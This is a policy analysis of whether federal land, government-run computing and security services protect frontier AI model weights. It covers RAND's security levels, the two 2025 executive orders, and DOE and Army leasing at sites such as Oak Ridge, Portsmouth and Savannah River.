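# Federal Sites and Government-Hosted Computing as a Security Subsidy for AI Developers

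## What has to be protected and what the government can give

A small number of private companies build the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. If the US government wants to keep those models away from foreign states, it can give the companies money to spend on security or a guarded place to train or store their models. Since 2025 it has taken some steps toward providing guarded places. Executive orders have opened federal land to private AI data centers, and the government has called for high-security data centers to serve defense and intelligence users.

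Much of the land belongs to the military or to the Department of Energy (DOE). DOE has long experience guarding secrets because its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs the nuclear weapons sites. Whether a site on this land protects a model better than a cash subsidy depends on what a thief is after and exactly what the government provides.

### Why a copy is worth stealing

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute its outputs. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND, singled them out because one file holds the product of the developer's computing power, data and research. The report cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. To run the model, the thief then needs only computers, which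 are cheap by comparison, and the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the thief might work out from the weights.

Misuse of a stolen model may do more harm than the developer's financial loss. Most customers reach a model through an API, an interface that takes in requests and sends back answers without exposing the weights. The developer can monitor that traffic and block dangerous uses, and can also train the model to refuse them. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that both defenses fail once the weights are stolen. The thief can run the copy on machines the developer doesn't monitor and remove the refusals with a little further training.

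According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025, though RAND counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two. I would not take much comfort from this, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

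### How training, storage and serving expose the weights

During training, the weights sit in the memory of many AI chips and change constantly. The chips need them unencrypted to compute with them, and engineers need access to the system to keep it running. A finished model in storage is easier to protect because the developer can encrypt it and disconnect the machine from the network, but stray copies are a problem. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, an industry group that works on defenses against the strongest states. In her conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

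A model is hardest to protect while it is serving customers, because it has to stay online. Customers can also imitate it without going near the building, by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a technique known as distillation. RAND's strictest set of measures puts weights on a completely isolated network but makes an exception for models in production, where RAND said more research was needed. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a developer could keep serving a model at all under that kind of protection. A secure, isolated site therefore works well for storing a model, less well for training one, and poorly for serving one to millions of users.

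Someone can gain access to a model without obtaining its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which a fence around the data center would not have prevented. The models included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's own disclosures, reports that the exposure lasted roughly two weeks and that the intruders got no weights.

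Secure storage for model weights also does little to protect the research behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. These are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of them.

### RAND's five security levels

Most people in the field rate how well a developer protects its weights on the scale from RAND's 2024 study. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and asked which attackers could carry out each one. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a system can probably withstand, and set a benchmark of minimum measures for each level.

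| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures in the benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can touch the weights, two independent layers of security |
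| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The top security level, SL5, is meant to withstand a far more capable attacker than the levels below it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of detailed requirements, describes that attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. RAND's benchmark for SL5 includes protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most closely held intelligence. The government keeps that intelligence in sensitive compartmented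 information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or buildings accredited for the purpose.

The scale is less precise than its numbering suggests. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority. RAND also said explicitly that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime. Placing a company "at SL3" is therefore a judgment that outsiders usually can't check.

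### Where the leading developers stand

In May 2025 Thiergart's personal estimate was that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and that some were much further behind. A 2026 newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said its protections were aimed at most attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded states that can chain together zero-days (software flaws the vendor does not yet know about) and "sophisticated insiders", by which it meant people who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so even an estimate of "roughly SL3" looks a little generous for Anthropic.

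One of the ten controls that Anthropic listed limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. Weights run to terabytes. To use invented figures, a two-terabyte file would take about 18 days to copy out at 10 megabits per second, which would give defenders time to notice. Another control requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights.

The latest account dates from August 2026. According to rud.is, Anthropic stated in its second risk report of the year that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet protect its weights against sophisticated insiders and the best state attackers. Anthropic also gave reasons to expect the problem to grow. Developers keep adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies, and stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as developers close off other ways of extracting a model's abilities.

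*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers could reach SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two to three years on private investment, while SL5 would take at least five years with active government support. The paper does not explain how it reached these numbers, and it discloses that several of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells security assessments to AI developers. The one-year figure for SL3 also fits poorly with the view that the leading companies are already there. Still, I know of no better public estimate, and Anthropic's plans are consistent with it. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set July 2027 as the target for a broad hardening of its internal systems. In May 2026 it added that early discussions had made it skeptical that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks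 powerful AI may arrive.

Incentives explain some of the delay. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends SL4 for models that reach the developer's first threshold for automating AI research, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it. Strict security slows research, and a company that adopts it alone may fall behind its rivals. The developer also argues that, for some other capabilities, the innovation lost to higher security levels would probably outweigh their benefits.

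### Subsidies, hardening and additionality

Gekker and colleagues argue for public help on economic grounds. Each further layer of security costs a company much more than the one before, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, so without help the company will add too few layers.

A pharmacy has the same problem on a small scale. Suppose it stocks opioids, and a burglary would harm the town far more than the pharmacist, who has insurance. The town could pay for a steel door and an alarm. Such measures, which make a building, network or organization more resistant to theft and sabotage, are called hardening. Or the town could let the pharmacist keep the drugs overnight in the police station's strongroom. That would be an in-kind subsidy, which is help in the form of goods, land, facilities or services rather than money.

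If the pharmacist would have spent $6,000 on the steel door anyway, and uses a $10,000 grant from the town to buy the door and a $4,000 alarm, the grant has added only the alarm. Economists call the part of a result that would not have happened without the subsidy its additionality. The same test applies to the strongroom. It adds a lot if the pharmacist could never have built anything like it, and less if the pharmacist responds by canceling the door. Either way, the drugs go back on the counter in the morning, much as a model's weights have to go back online for customers to use the model.

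### Four kinds of help in kind

The phrase "putting AI on federal land" covers at least three arrangements, and the government can also help in a fourth way that doesn't involve land. The table shows the usual division of roles, though a particular contract can change it.

| Kind of help | Who owns what | Who guards | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land outside a guarded area | Government owns the land, developer owns the buildings and computers | Developer | Developer |
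| Land inside a guarded area | Same | Government guards the perimeter, developer guards its own building | Government for the perimeter, developer for the rest |
| Government-run computing facility | Government owns the land, buildings and computers | Government or its contractor | Government, which may charge for use |
| Security services | Developer owns or rents its own site | Developer, with government advice and intelligence | Government for its own staff, developer for the changes it makes |

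The first two usually rest on a ground lease, a long lease of land on which the tenant builds and pays for its own buildings. If the plot lies outside the fence, the tenant gets land and perhaps a good power connection, but no more security than it would have on a private plot nearby. If the plot lies inside the fence, a stranger has to get past the government's guards first. That helps against burglars and saboteurs, but the tenant still has to defend the data center's network connection. The term "protected facility" should mean a data center whose security the government supplies or enforces, at least in part, rather than any data center on federal land.

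In a government-run facility, the developer runs its model on machines it does not own. Officials have approved some of these machines for classified computing, which involves secret government information, and keep them separate from public networks. This protection is the most complete of the four, but it covers only the copy of the model inside the facility. RAND warned that less secure copies elsewhere can undo an otherwise thorough defense. If a developer keeps one copy in a government facility but still serves customers from commercial data centers, thieves can take the easier route of stealing a copy from those data centers.

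The government can provide security services to a developer wherever it is located. Gekker and colleagues list several that they think private firms cannot replicate. Intelligence agencies can share what they know about who is attacking and how. Government hackers can test a company's defenses with methods that no private tester has. Counterintelligence officers can look for foreign agents. The government can also vet staff far more deeply than an ordinary employer, whose checks typically cover criminal records and past jobs. A clearance investigation also covers a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel. Gekker and colleagues point to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit. Moving to a military base would not keep out an insider like this, because the gates admit employees with valid badges.

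Vetting is also where government practice suits the industry least. Thiergart argued that US clearances take too long for AI companies and would exclude many of their technical staff, some of them irreplaceable, because they are not US citizens. She thought the companies would need a new form of vetting.

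## How federal land is leased to AI data center developers

Federal agencies lease land to data center developers through a fairly standard sequence. The agency that controls the land needs a law that allows it to lease. It asks companies whether they are interested, picks its sites, and publishes a solicitation, which invites bids and sets out the main terms. It then chooses a bidder, negotiates, and signs a lease. The Department of Energy worked through the early steps in 2025. The terms it published leave security to the tenant, so its leases subsidize land, permits and power more than security.

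### The laws that allow a lease

DOE grants leases and easements (narrower rights to use land for something like a power line) mainly under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The armed services lease land on their bases under 10 U.S.C. 2667. These laws permit leasing but don't require it, so much depends on how the president tells agencies to use these powers. In 2025, two presidents gave agencies very different instructions about six months apart.

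### What Executive Order 14141 asked of tenants

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. It directed the defense and energy secretaries to look for at least three sites each that could host a frontier AI data center, meaning one able to train a model at or near the state of the art. Bidders would submit a security plan, including rules on which people and materials could enter, and the secretaries would weigh their security measures when choosing a winner.

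The broadest duty in the winners' leases would have been to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. Supply-chain security means making sure that equipment and software do not arrive already compromised. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, would have chosen the standards with its AI Safety Institute. The clause named model weights among the property that tenants had to protect, including both weights a tenant developed at the site and weights it stored there. Read broadly, the clause would still have applied to a model after the tenant copied it to another data center, which would have partly addressed RAND's warning about less secure copies elsewhere.

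Another clause gave the defense secretary a year to issue regulations protecting the computing hardware at frontier AI sites on military land, with penalties for violations. DOE was to impose essentially the same rules on its land as far as the law allowed. The regulations had to include the high-impact standards of FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services. Agencies use those standards for their most sensitive unclassified data. RAND's benchmark for SL5 is much stricter, so the order would probably have raised minimum security at these sites without making them safe from the best state attackers.

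The order required anyone owning or operating a frontier data center on federal land to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to jointly evaluate and study models for national security and other significant risks. This applied to any model the tenant developed, ran or stored at the site, so it could have included customers' models. Tenants would also have taken part in regular assessments of their models' implications for national security. The order did not require a model to pass any evaluation before the tenant released it.

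Executive Order 14141 required tenants to pay every cost that the project caused, including the government's own environmental reviews, plus the fair market value of the land. In effect, the White House was using federal land as leverage to get developers to accept security rules that they could avoid on private sites. That makes the order closer to regulation than to a subsidy, though it could still have produced a protected facility, since the government would have enforced the security even if it did not supply it. The secretaries could soften these terms, because each lease term applied only so far as it fit their legal authority and their view of national defense or the public interest.

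### What survived in Executive Order 14318

President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, about six months before the hardware regulations were due. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), is mostly about building quickly. It covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, along with the power plants, chips and other equipment they depend on.

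| Subject | Executive Order 14141 (January 2025) | Executive Order 14318 (July 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sites | Defense and DOE each look for at least three | DOE and Interior offer sites; Defense leases land when its secretary sees fit |
| Security of weights, data and equipment | Tenant follows government-chosen standards | No such duty |
| Computing hardware | Regulations within a year, with penalties | No such duty |
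| Testing of models | Tenant signs an agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No such duty |
| Investors | Tenant reports them and limits any the secretaries object to | No such duty |
| Government use of models | Tenant offers access for national security work at market rates or better | No such duty |
| Costs | Tenant pays all, including market rent | Silent on rent; Commerce to arrange loans, grants and tax incentives |
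| Power | Tenant obtains enough new clean power | Faster permits for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |

The text of the new order keeps none of the tenant's duties on security or testing. National security is one of several grounds on which a project can qualify for faster treatment, and a general limit on the financial support that agencies identify. The order does not tie that support to how well a company protects its models.

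The only security condition on leasing applies to military land, which the defense secretary may lease "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection is the military's term for keeping its own people and equipment safe, so this clause mainly protects the base from the tenant. The leases must also support the department's own energy, workforce and mission needs. The Army then made its own offer of land in 2026.

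As landlords, agencies can still write security conditions into their leases, and DOE has written some. Revoking the first order removed the president's instruction to do so and the common standards that would have applied at every site.

### From 16 candidate sites to four

Under the January order, the Department of Energy (DOE) should have opened bidding by March 31, 2025. Instead, it published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) in early April. A request for information is a survey that doesn't commit the agency to anything or give respondents a claim on the land. DOE kept roughly to the order's timetable, aiming for construction to start by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027.

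DOE named 16 candidate sites in the request, including civilian research laboratories such as Argonne and Fermilab, as well as Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, and Pantex, which assembles them. It listed "secure locations" among the advantages of its land, alongside power and the chance to work with its researchers. But only one of its more than 50 questions to companies mentioned the physical security and cybersecurity of the data centers, in a list of possible challenges that also included the timeline. DOE also warned that tenants might have to bear all costs and liabilities, including the cost of upgrades to the power grid.

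On July 24, the day after the new executive order, the Department of Energy (DOE) chose Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It explained the choice in terms of power generation, grid reliability and energy costs, and said the projects would strengthen national security, but did not mention protecting models. DOE dropped Los Alamos, Pantex and most other weapons sites for now, but said other sites could issue solicitations later, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. The White House's AI Action Plan, released that same week, called for high-security data centers, but separately from this leasing program.

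DOE issued the four solicitations between early September and the end of October. Most of the dates below come from a comparison by the law firm Perkins Coie.

| Site | Office that issued the solicitation | Issued | Proposals due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | DOE's Idaho Operations Office | September 8, 2025 | November 7, 2025 |
| Oak Ridge | DOE's Offices of Science and Environmental Management | September 30, 2025 | December 1, 2025 |
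| Savannah River | NNSA | September 30, 2025 | December 6, 2025, later January 9, 2026 |
| Paducah | DOE's Office of Environmental Management | October 31, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |

The amount of land varies widely by site. Savannah River offered ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*. Akers's December 2025 presentation, *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors*, gave up to 700 acres for Paducah and about 245 for Oak Ridge.

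### Who provides the security

The land that the Department of Energy (DOE) offered at Oak Ridge in its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) comes with little protection. Neither of the two areas is behind a guarded fence, and DOE states that both have "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions". Area A is 95 acres at a highway intersection, just west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory and outside its fence. Area B, up to 150 acres, is where the K-25 plant enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project. It is now in the middle of an industrial park, shares roads with its neighbors, and borders a history museum that has visitors every day.

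The lease covers only land, with no utilities or other government services unless the two sides negotiate them separately. The solicitation does not offer guards, so a tenant will probably have to hire its own. The tenant also pays for any fence or boundary marking that DOE considers necessary, and DOE must approve the type. The fence must not stop DOE from entering without notice in an emergency. The tenant arranges and pays for its own network connection and needs written permission to connect to any utility system that DOE owns. Such a site is what the first section called land outside a guarded area, where the government contributes almost nothing to security.

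DOE asks bidders for a Security Plan covering cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, similar to the one the January order required of bidders. DOE expects to refine the plan with the winning bidder, "based on existing standards", and then monitor security for the life of the lease. It can demand changes if it finds a risk, and can end the lease if the tenant cannot reduce a serious risk enough.

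DOE could use this power to require strong security measures, such as hardware limits on how fast data leaves the building (one of RAND's measures for SL4), but it is not obliged to. The solicitation does not specify which standards it refers to, and it does not mention model weights or tests of models. Its other security terms mostly concern DOE's own operations, such as a ban on structures and activities that would harm the security of the wider site. Whether a data center at Oak Ridge becomes a protected facility therefore depends on a plan that DOE and the tenant write after the selection.

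DOE's scoring gives bidders little reason to compete on security. Of the five factors DOE uses to judge proposals, the return to the government and the bidder's finances count most. The project plan is one of the two factors that count least, and the Security Plan is one of its 17 elements. DOE also considers a bidder's willingness to follow security requirements as part of its organization and experience, a factor that falls in the middle. A bidder would probably gain less in the ranking by spending an extra $50 million on protecting model weights than by adding the same amount to its rent offer.

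It is also unclear whose models the plan would protect. The Oak Ridge solicitation is open to data center operators, energy companies and consortia, none of which has to develop AI. A tenant that doesn't develop AI might build the data center and rent computing power to a frontier developer. DOE's lease and enforcement powers would then apply to the tenant rather than the company that owns the weights. However, bidders must describe who will use the data center and get DOE's approval for any sublease.

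### Who pays for the rest, and what rent is due

Bidders at Oak Ridge propose their own rent for the development, construction and operating periods, and must support it with market evidence for similar land. DOE may accept some payment in kind where the law allows, such as computing time for its researchers. The project must be viable without government contributions, except possibly a loan.

The tenant takes the land as it is. Groundwater under part of Area B contains solvents and technetium-99, a radioactive by-product of uranium processing. Tenants may not use the groundwater, need DOE's approval to excavate, and must keep vapors from the soil out of their buildings. The tenant surveys the land and its contaminants at the start of the lease. When the lease ends, it must remove any buildings DOE wants removed and restore the land to its condition at signing. DOE requires a bond to guarantee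 money for the demolition. DOE can also keep the buildings without paying for them.

Terms at the other sites look similar. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reports that DOE provides no funding at Idaho, that applicants pay for everything from design to decommissioning, and that rent is mainly in cash. At Savannah River, too, the private partners build, operate and decommission the projects and arrange their own utility connections. A summary of the Paducah solicitation, the Department of Energy's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*, mentions no DOE funding but says that DOE will offer site services that the tenant reimburses. If those services included guards, the tenant would be buying protection from the government. That protection might be worth having, but it would be a subsidy only if the price was low.

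A tenant that wants a federal loan has another reason to pay full rent. DOE's Loan Programs Office can lend up to 80 percent of an energy project's eligible costs for up to 30 years. The law generally bars these loans for projects that also benefit from other federal support, but it makes an exception for projects on federal land if the tenant pays fair market rent to the Treasury, entirely in cash. If a tenant hoped to borrow $800 million for a $1 billion power plant beside its data center, accepting a $1 million annual discount on the land or paying part of the rent in computing time could put the whole loan at risk.

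If the rent is at market rates, the subsidy comes mainly from access to large plots that already have power lines, water and fiber nearby, and from the chance of a loan. At Oak Ridge, 500-kilovolt lines cross the north end of Area A. According to the Paducah summary, an easy upgrade would bring that site's available power to 82 megawatts, with the potential for more than 500.

The permitting benefit is more mixed. Local zoning does not apply to Area A, and a 2011 environmental assessment already covers a range of industrial uses at Area B. Executive Order 14318 also directs agencies to exempt more data center projects from detailed environmental review. However, DOE's decision to sign a lease is itself a federal action subject to environmental law. A developer on private land may not need a federal review at all, and much of the order's faster permitting also applies to private sites.

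### Limits on foreign owners

DOE kept most of Executive Order 14141's ownership provisions, although the new order dropped them. At Oak Ridge, a bidder must be organized under US law, have majority American ownership and control, and have a physical place of business in the country. The Paducah summary lists the same conditions. Foreign investors can therefore hold a minority stake, subject to a review for what DOE calls undue foreign influence.

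DOE also bars "entities of concern" from taking part. These include firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organizations. Bidders and their partners disclose their foreign connections and have 15 business days to report any change that makes the disclosure inaccurate. DOE can exclude a person or company from a project, or end the lease, and nobody can appeal its decision on the review.

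Some clauses that DOE may add to a lease deal more directly with theft. They require advance notice if a tenant plans to use equipment with source code written in a "foreign country of concern", or internet-connected equipment from such a country. They also require notice if any entity from such a country will have physical or remote access to the equipment after delivery. These are useful checks on the supply chain, and they cover routes into a data center that physical barriers don't block.

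DOE's rules at Oak Ridge leave a gap around customers and staff. The January order's investor rules extended to people involved in developing, operating or using the AI models that ran on the site. DOE's rules focus on the bidder and the project's participants, and a company that only rents computing power may not count as a participant. The solicitation also sets no vetting standard for the engineers who handle the model weights, and ownership rules would not have stopped the former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets.

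### From selection to a signed lease

DOE has broad discretion in choosing among proposals. Because it is leasing out land, not buying goods or services, the usual federal purchasing rules do not apply. At Oak Ridge, it can narrow the field of bidders at any point without telling them, select several, or reject them all.

Negotiations start from a term sheet, a short, non-binding outline of the deal. DOE hoped to finish within 90 days of the bidding deadline. The talks end automatically when the period runs out unless DOE extends it. The final Security Plan must be completed during this process, when both sides want to move fast.

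A selected developer does not yet have a lease. When NNSA selected the contractor Amentum at Savannah River, it said that this was not a final award and that any agreement still depended on negotiations, permits, and safety and security evaluations. DOE must also complete an environmental review. At Oak Ridge, it may sign a conditional lease before the review is done, but the tenant typically cannot break ground until then, and DOE would end the lease if it decided against the project.

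Building takes even longer. DOE expected data center developers at Oak Ridge to need six to 18 months for development and another one to two years for construction. Akers said DOE planned to announce its choice there in the first half of 2026. On those estimates, a data center would open between mid-2027 and the end of 2029, even if negotiations took no time.

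## What has been agreed at each federal site

DOE's largest data center project so far is at Portsmouth, Ohio, which was not among the four sites it chose in July 2025. OpenAI has agreed to be the customer there. DOE has also picked companies for Paducah and Savannah River, and has turned down the Oak Ridge proposals for now. The companies and agencies have published a good deal about the land, power and money involved, but in their main announcements they do not mention government guards, staff vetting or security testing. On the public evidence, then, none of these sites is a protected facility yet.

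### OpenAI's lease at Portsmouth

The Portsmouth plant enriched uranium for the military and for commercial reactors for decades. In March 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Commerce Department announced that they would redevelop the land with the utility AEP Ohio and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank (DOE, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*, 2026). SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is the developer.

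On August 17, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had secured about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at the campus under a 20-year lease. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, which will use only Nvidia's AI hardware. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the rest by 2032. It said it needs the capacity for frontier training and for its products. The site would therefore hold model weights while they are being used to serve customers, which is when they are hardest to protect.

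Other accounts, including Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026), put the campus at 10 gigawatts. Both figures can be right. *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), a statement from SB Energy's law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, describes a 10-gigawatt data center where OpenAI is the customer for 8 gigawatts of IT capacity, meaning power for the computers themselves. Cooling and electrical losses probably account for most of the difference.

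The local reporter Salley (2026) writes in *Beyond the PORTS Fence* that SB Energy has contracted for 17 buildings with 8,024 megawatts of IT capacity in total, and that an OpenAI affiliate has a separate lease for each building. Salley's source is the registration statement that SB Energy filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The leases let the tenant terminate if SB Energy misses certain milestones, according to *Route 23, Ohio*, by the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). OpenAI could presumably end up with fewer buildings without the whole deal ending.

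Those leases are between private companies. SB Energy also needs a ground lease from DOE for anything it builds on federal land, and DOE had not completed that lease by late August. Pounds reported at the time, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that the department was focusing on completing and signing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah.

### Most of the Portsmouth campus will be on private land

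In April, the Department of Energy's *Special Report Details World's Largest AI Data Center at Portsmouth Site* (2026) described a data center "on leased land" at the federal site. By the end of May, SB Energy was applying for permits to build the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land beside the site, according to *Portsmouth Data Center*, its request for help from the federal Permitting Council. The company said in the request that it was not asking the Department of Energy for any permitting support.

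OpenAI's August announcement described a project on both private land and cleaned-up land that DOE controls. The announcement did not give the split, but SB Energy's registration statement did. According to Salley, the company expects to put a substantial majority of the buildings outside DOE property.

The plans have changed again since then. SB Energy had asked Ohio's environmental regulator for permission to disturb streams and wetlands on a little over 1,000 private acres. Forster (2026) reported in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*, for the public broadcaster WOUB, that the company had cut that area to less than 500 acres by mid-November. SB Energy told Forster that it still plans 10 gigawatts in the county and that the application does not cover all of its projects. Buildings could therefore go on other private parcels rather than back onto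 federal land.

When a building is on private land next to a DOE site, DOE has no ground lease through which to enforce rules on security or foreign ownership. A SoftBank subsidiary would struggle to meet the ownership rule that DOE set at Oak Ridge, but Portsmouth was not part of that round of bidding, so DOE may have set different terms for the land it leases out there.

OpenAI evidently did not need federal land for most of the buildings to make the deal worthwhile. That suggests the land at Portsmouth adds little security, and perhaps little construction, beyond what would have happened anyway. The companies probably wanted the infrastructure at and around the old plant. SB Energy told investors that the transmission lines there have spare capacity partly because the plant closed, and OpenAI said the project is working with DOE on using the site's existing water system.

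### Where the public money goes

SB Energy wrote in its Permitting Council filing that it does not expect federal financing for the data center complex. Private companies carry most of the risk. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and has agreed to buy another $1.5 billion of shares if SB Energy goes public. Nvidia is also guaranteeing up to $105 billion, which SB Energy could call on if OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying, according to Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available. Neither company has published a total cost, but a New York Times report cited in Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County* put it at up to $500 billion.

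Federal support is more likely to go into power. SB Energy plans about 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants, at a cost of $33 billion. It told the Permitting Council that the Commerce Department had awarded funding for them under the US–Japan trade agreement. But in a later filing for investors, it described the plants only as "expected to be funded" from commitments that depend on political and budgetary processes, and said it had signed no agreement with any government body about paying for, building, owning or running them.

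The most specific written subsidy comes from local government. *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* (Salley, 2026) reports that Pike County's commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet with SB Energy on November 18, which the two sides had finalized at 1:30 that morning. The term sheet would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years (Pike County, 2026). Instead, SB Energy would pay local schools and governments about $1.5 billion if it builds all 17. The county would receive $120 million of that by September 2029, even if no building were running. It would also receive $300 million as construction financing closes, provided a new port authority exempts the construction materials from sales tax. The county was still asking for public comments when the commissioners voted.

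### Paducah and Savannah River

DOE announced its choice for Paducah, Kentucky, on July 29, 2026. According to *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), the investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus. NextEra Energy will build and own 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage at or near the campus. DOE put the investment at more than $100 billion, all of it private, and expects construction to finish in 2031.

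DOE did not name an AI company that will use Paducah. Brookfield may rent the computers to one frontier developer, to several, or to companies that train no large models. Until it signs a tenant, nobody can say whose model weights the campus would hold or how much protection they would need.

At Savannah River in South Carolina, NNSA chose the engineering contractor Amentum in July to negotiate a phased lease. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) describes a 1-gigawatt data center with 2 gigawatts of its own generation, which would come from natural gas at first and advanced nuclear reactors later. Amentum's partners include DC BLOX, which builds digital infrastructure. The article gives no cost or opening date and names no AI tenant.

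Savannah River looks like the best candidate for a protected facility among DOE's projects. NNSA is used to guarding nuclear material, and Amentum has worked for the government for decades. But the site covers 310 square miles, so a data center there could be far from anything NNSA guards closely. The lease would cover the data center's location and the division of guard duties, but the two sides were still negotiating it when NNSA announced its choice.

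### Oak Ridge and Idaho

DOE received proposals for Oak Ridge, but Ben Williams, a spokesman for its cleanup office there, told Pounds in August 2026 that the department was turning them down for now. The only reason he gave was that DOE was focusing resources on Portsmouth and Paducah, and he said it had not ruled out large data centers at Oak Ridge in the future. Oak Ridge therefore has no tenant bound by the security plan that DOE asked bidders to provide.

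The 2026 reports on the other sites don't establish whether DOE has chosen a developer for the Idaho site. Its decision at Oak Ridge can't be used to infer the outcome in Idaho, because a different DOE office runs the Idaho bidding.

### The Army's offer at nine bases

The Army made a separate offer of land in November 2026. As Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reported in Newsweek, it invited companies to build on unused parts of nine bases:

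- Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington
- Fort Bragg, North Carolina
- Fort Hood, Texas
- Fort McCoy, Wisconsin
- Fort Rucker, Alabama
- Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas
- Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky
- Tooele Army Depot, Utah
- Sierra Army Depot, California

The leases would run for 25 years, with a possible extension. Proposals are due by January 18, 2027. The Army prefers a power plant together with a commercial data center. It will consider a power plant alone but will reject a data center without one. If the public grid fails, the site must restore power within an hour and keep it going for at least 14 days. The Army also wants developers to use water from sources such as recycled industrial water instead of aquifers.

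These terms suggest the Army hopes a private power plant inside the base will help it meet new Pentagon rules, which will require most US bases to run for at least three months without outside supplies.

The offer follows an earlier call for ideas from industry, which drew 200 proposals, according to *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026). Some of them may not have concerned AI, since the Army was also looking at manufacturing upgrades and other projects. By June it was moving ahead with data centers.

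A military base could still suit a frontier developer better than a former uranium plant that DOE is dismantling, because soldiers already control who enters many bases. But the Army could lease a plot at the edge of a base and give the tenant its own entrance.

### Why construction is slow

Officials held a largely ceremonial groundbreaking at Portsmouth on March 20, 2026. Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two buildings but no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SB Energy told Forster in November that it was starting to grade a limited area it already had permits for, and that it expected to begin building the first 800-megawatt phase before the end of the year.

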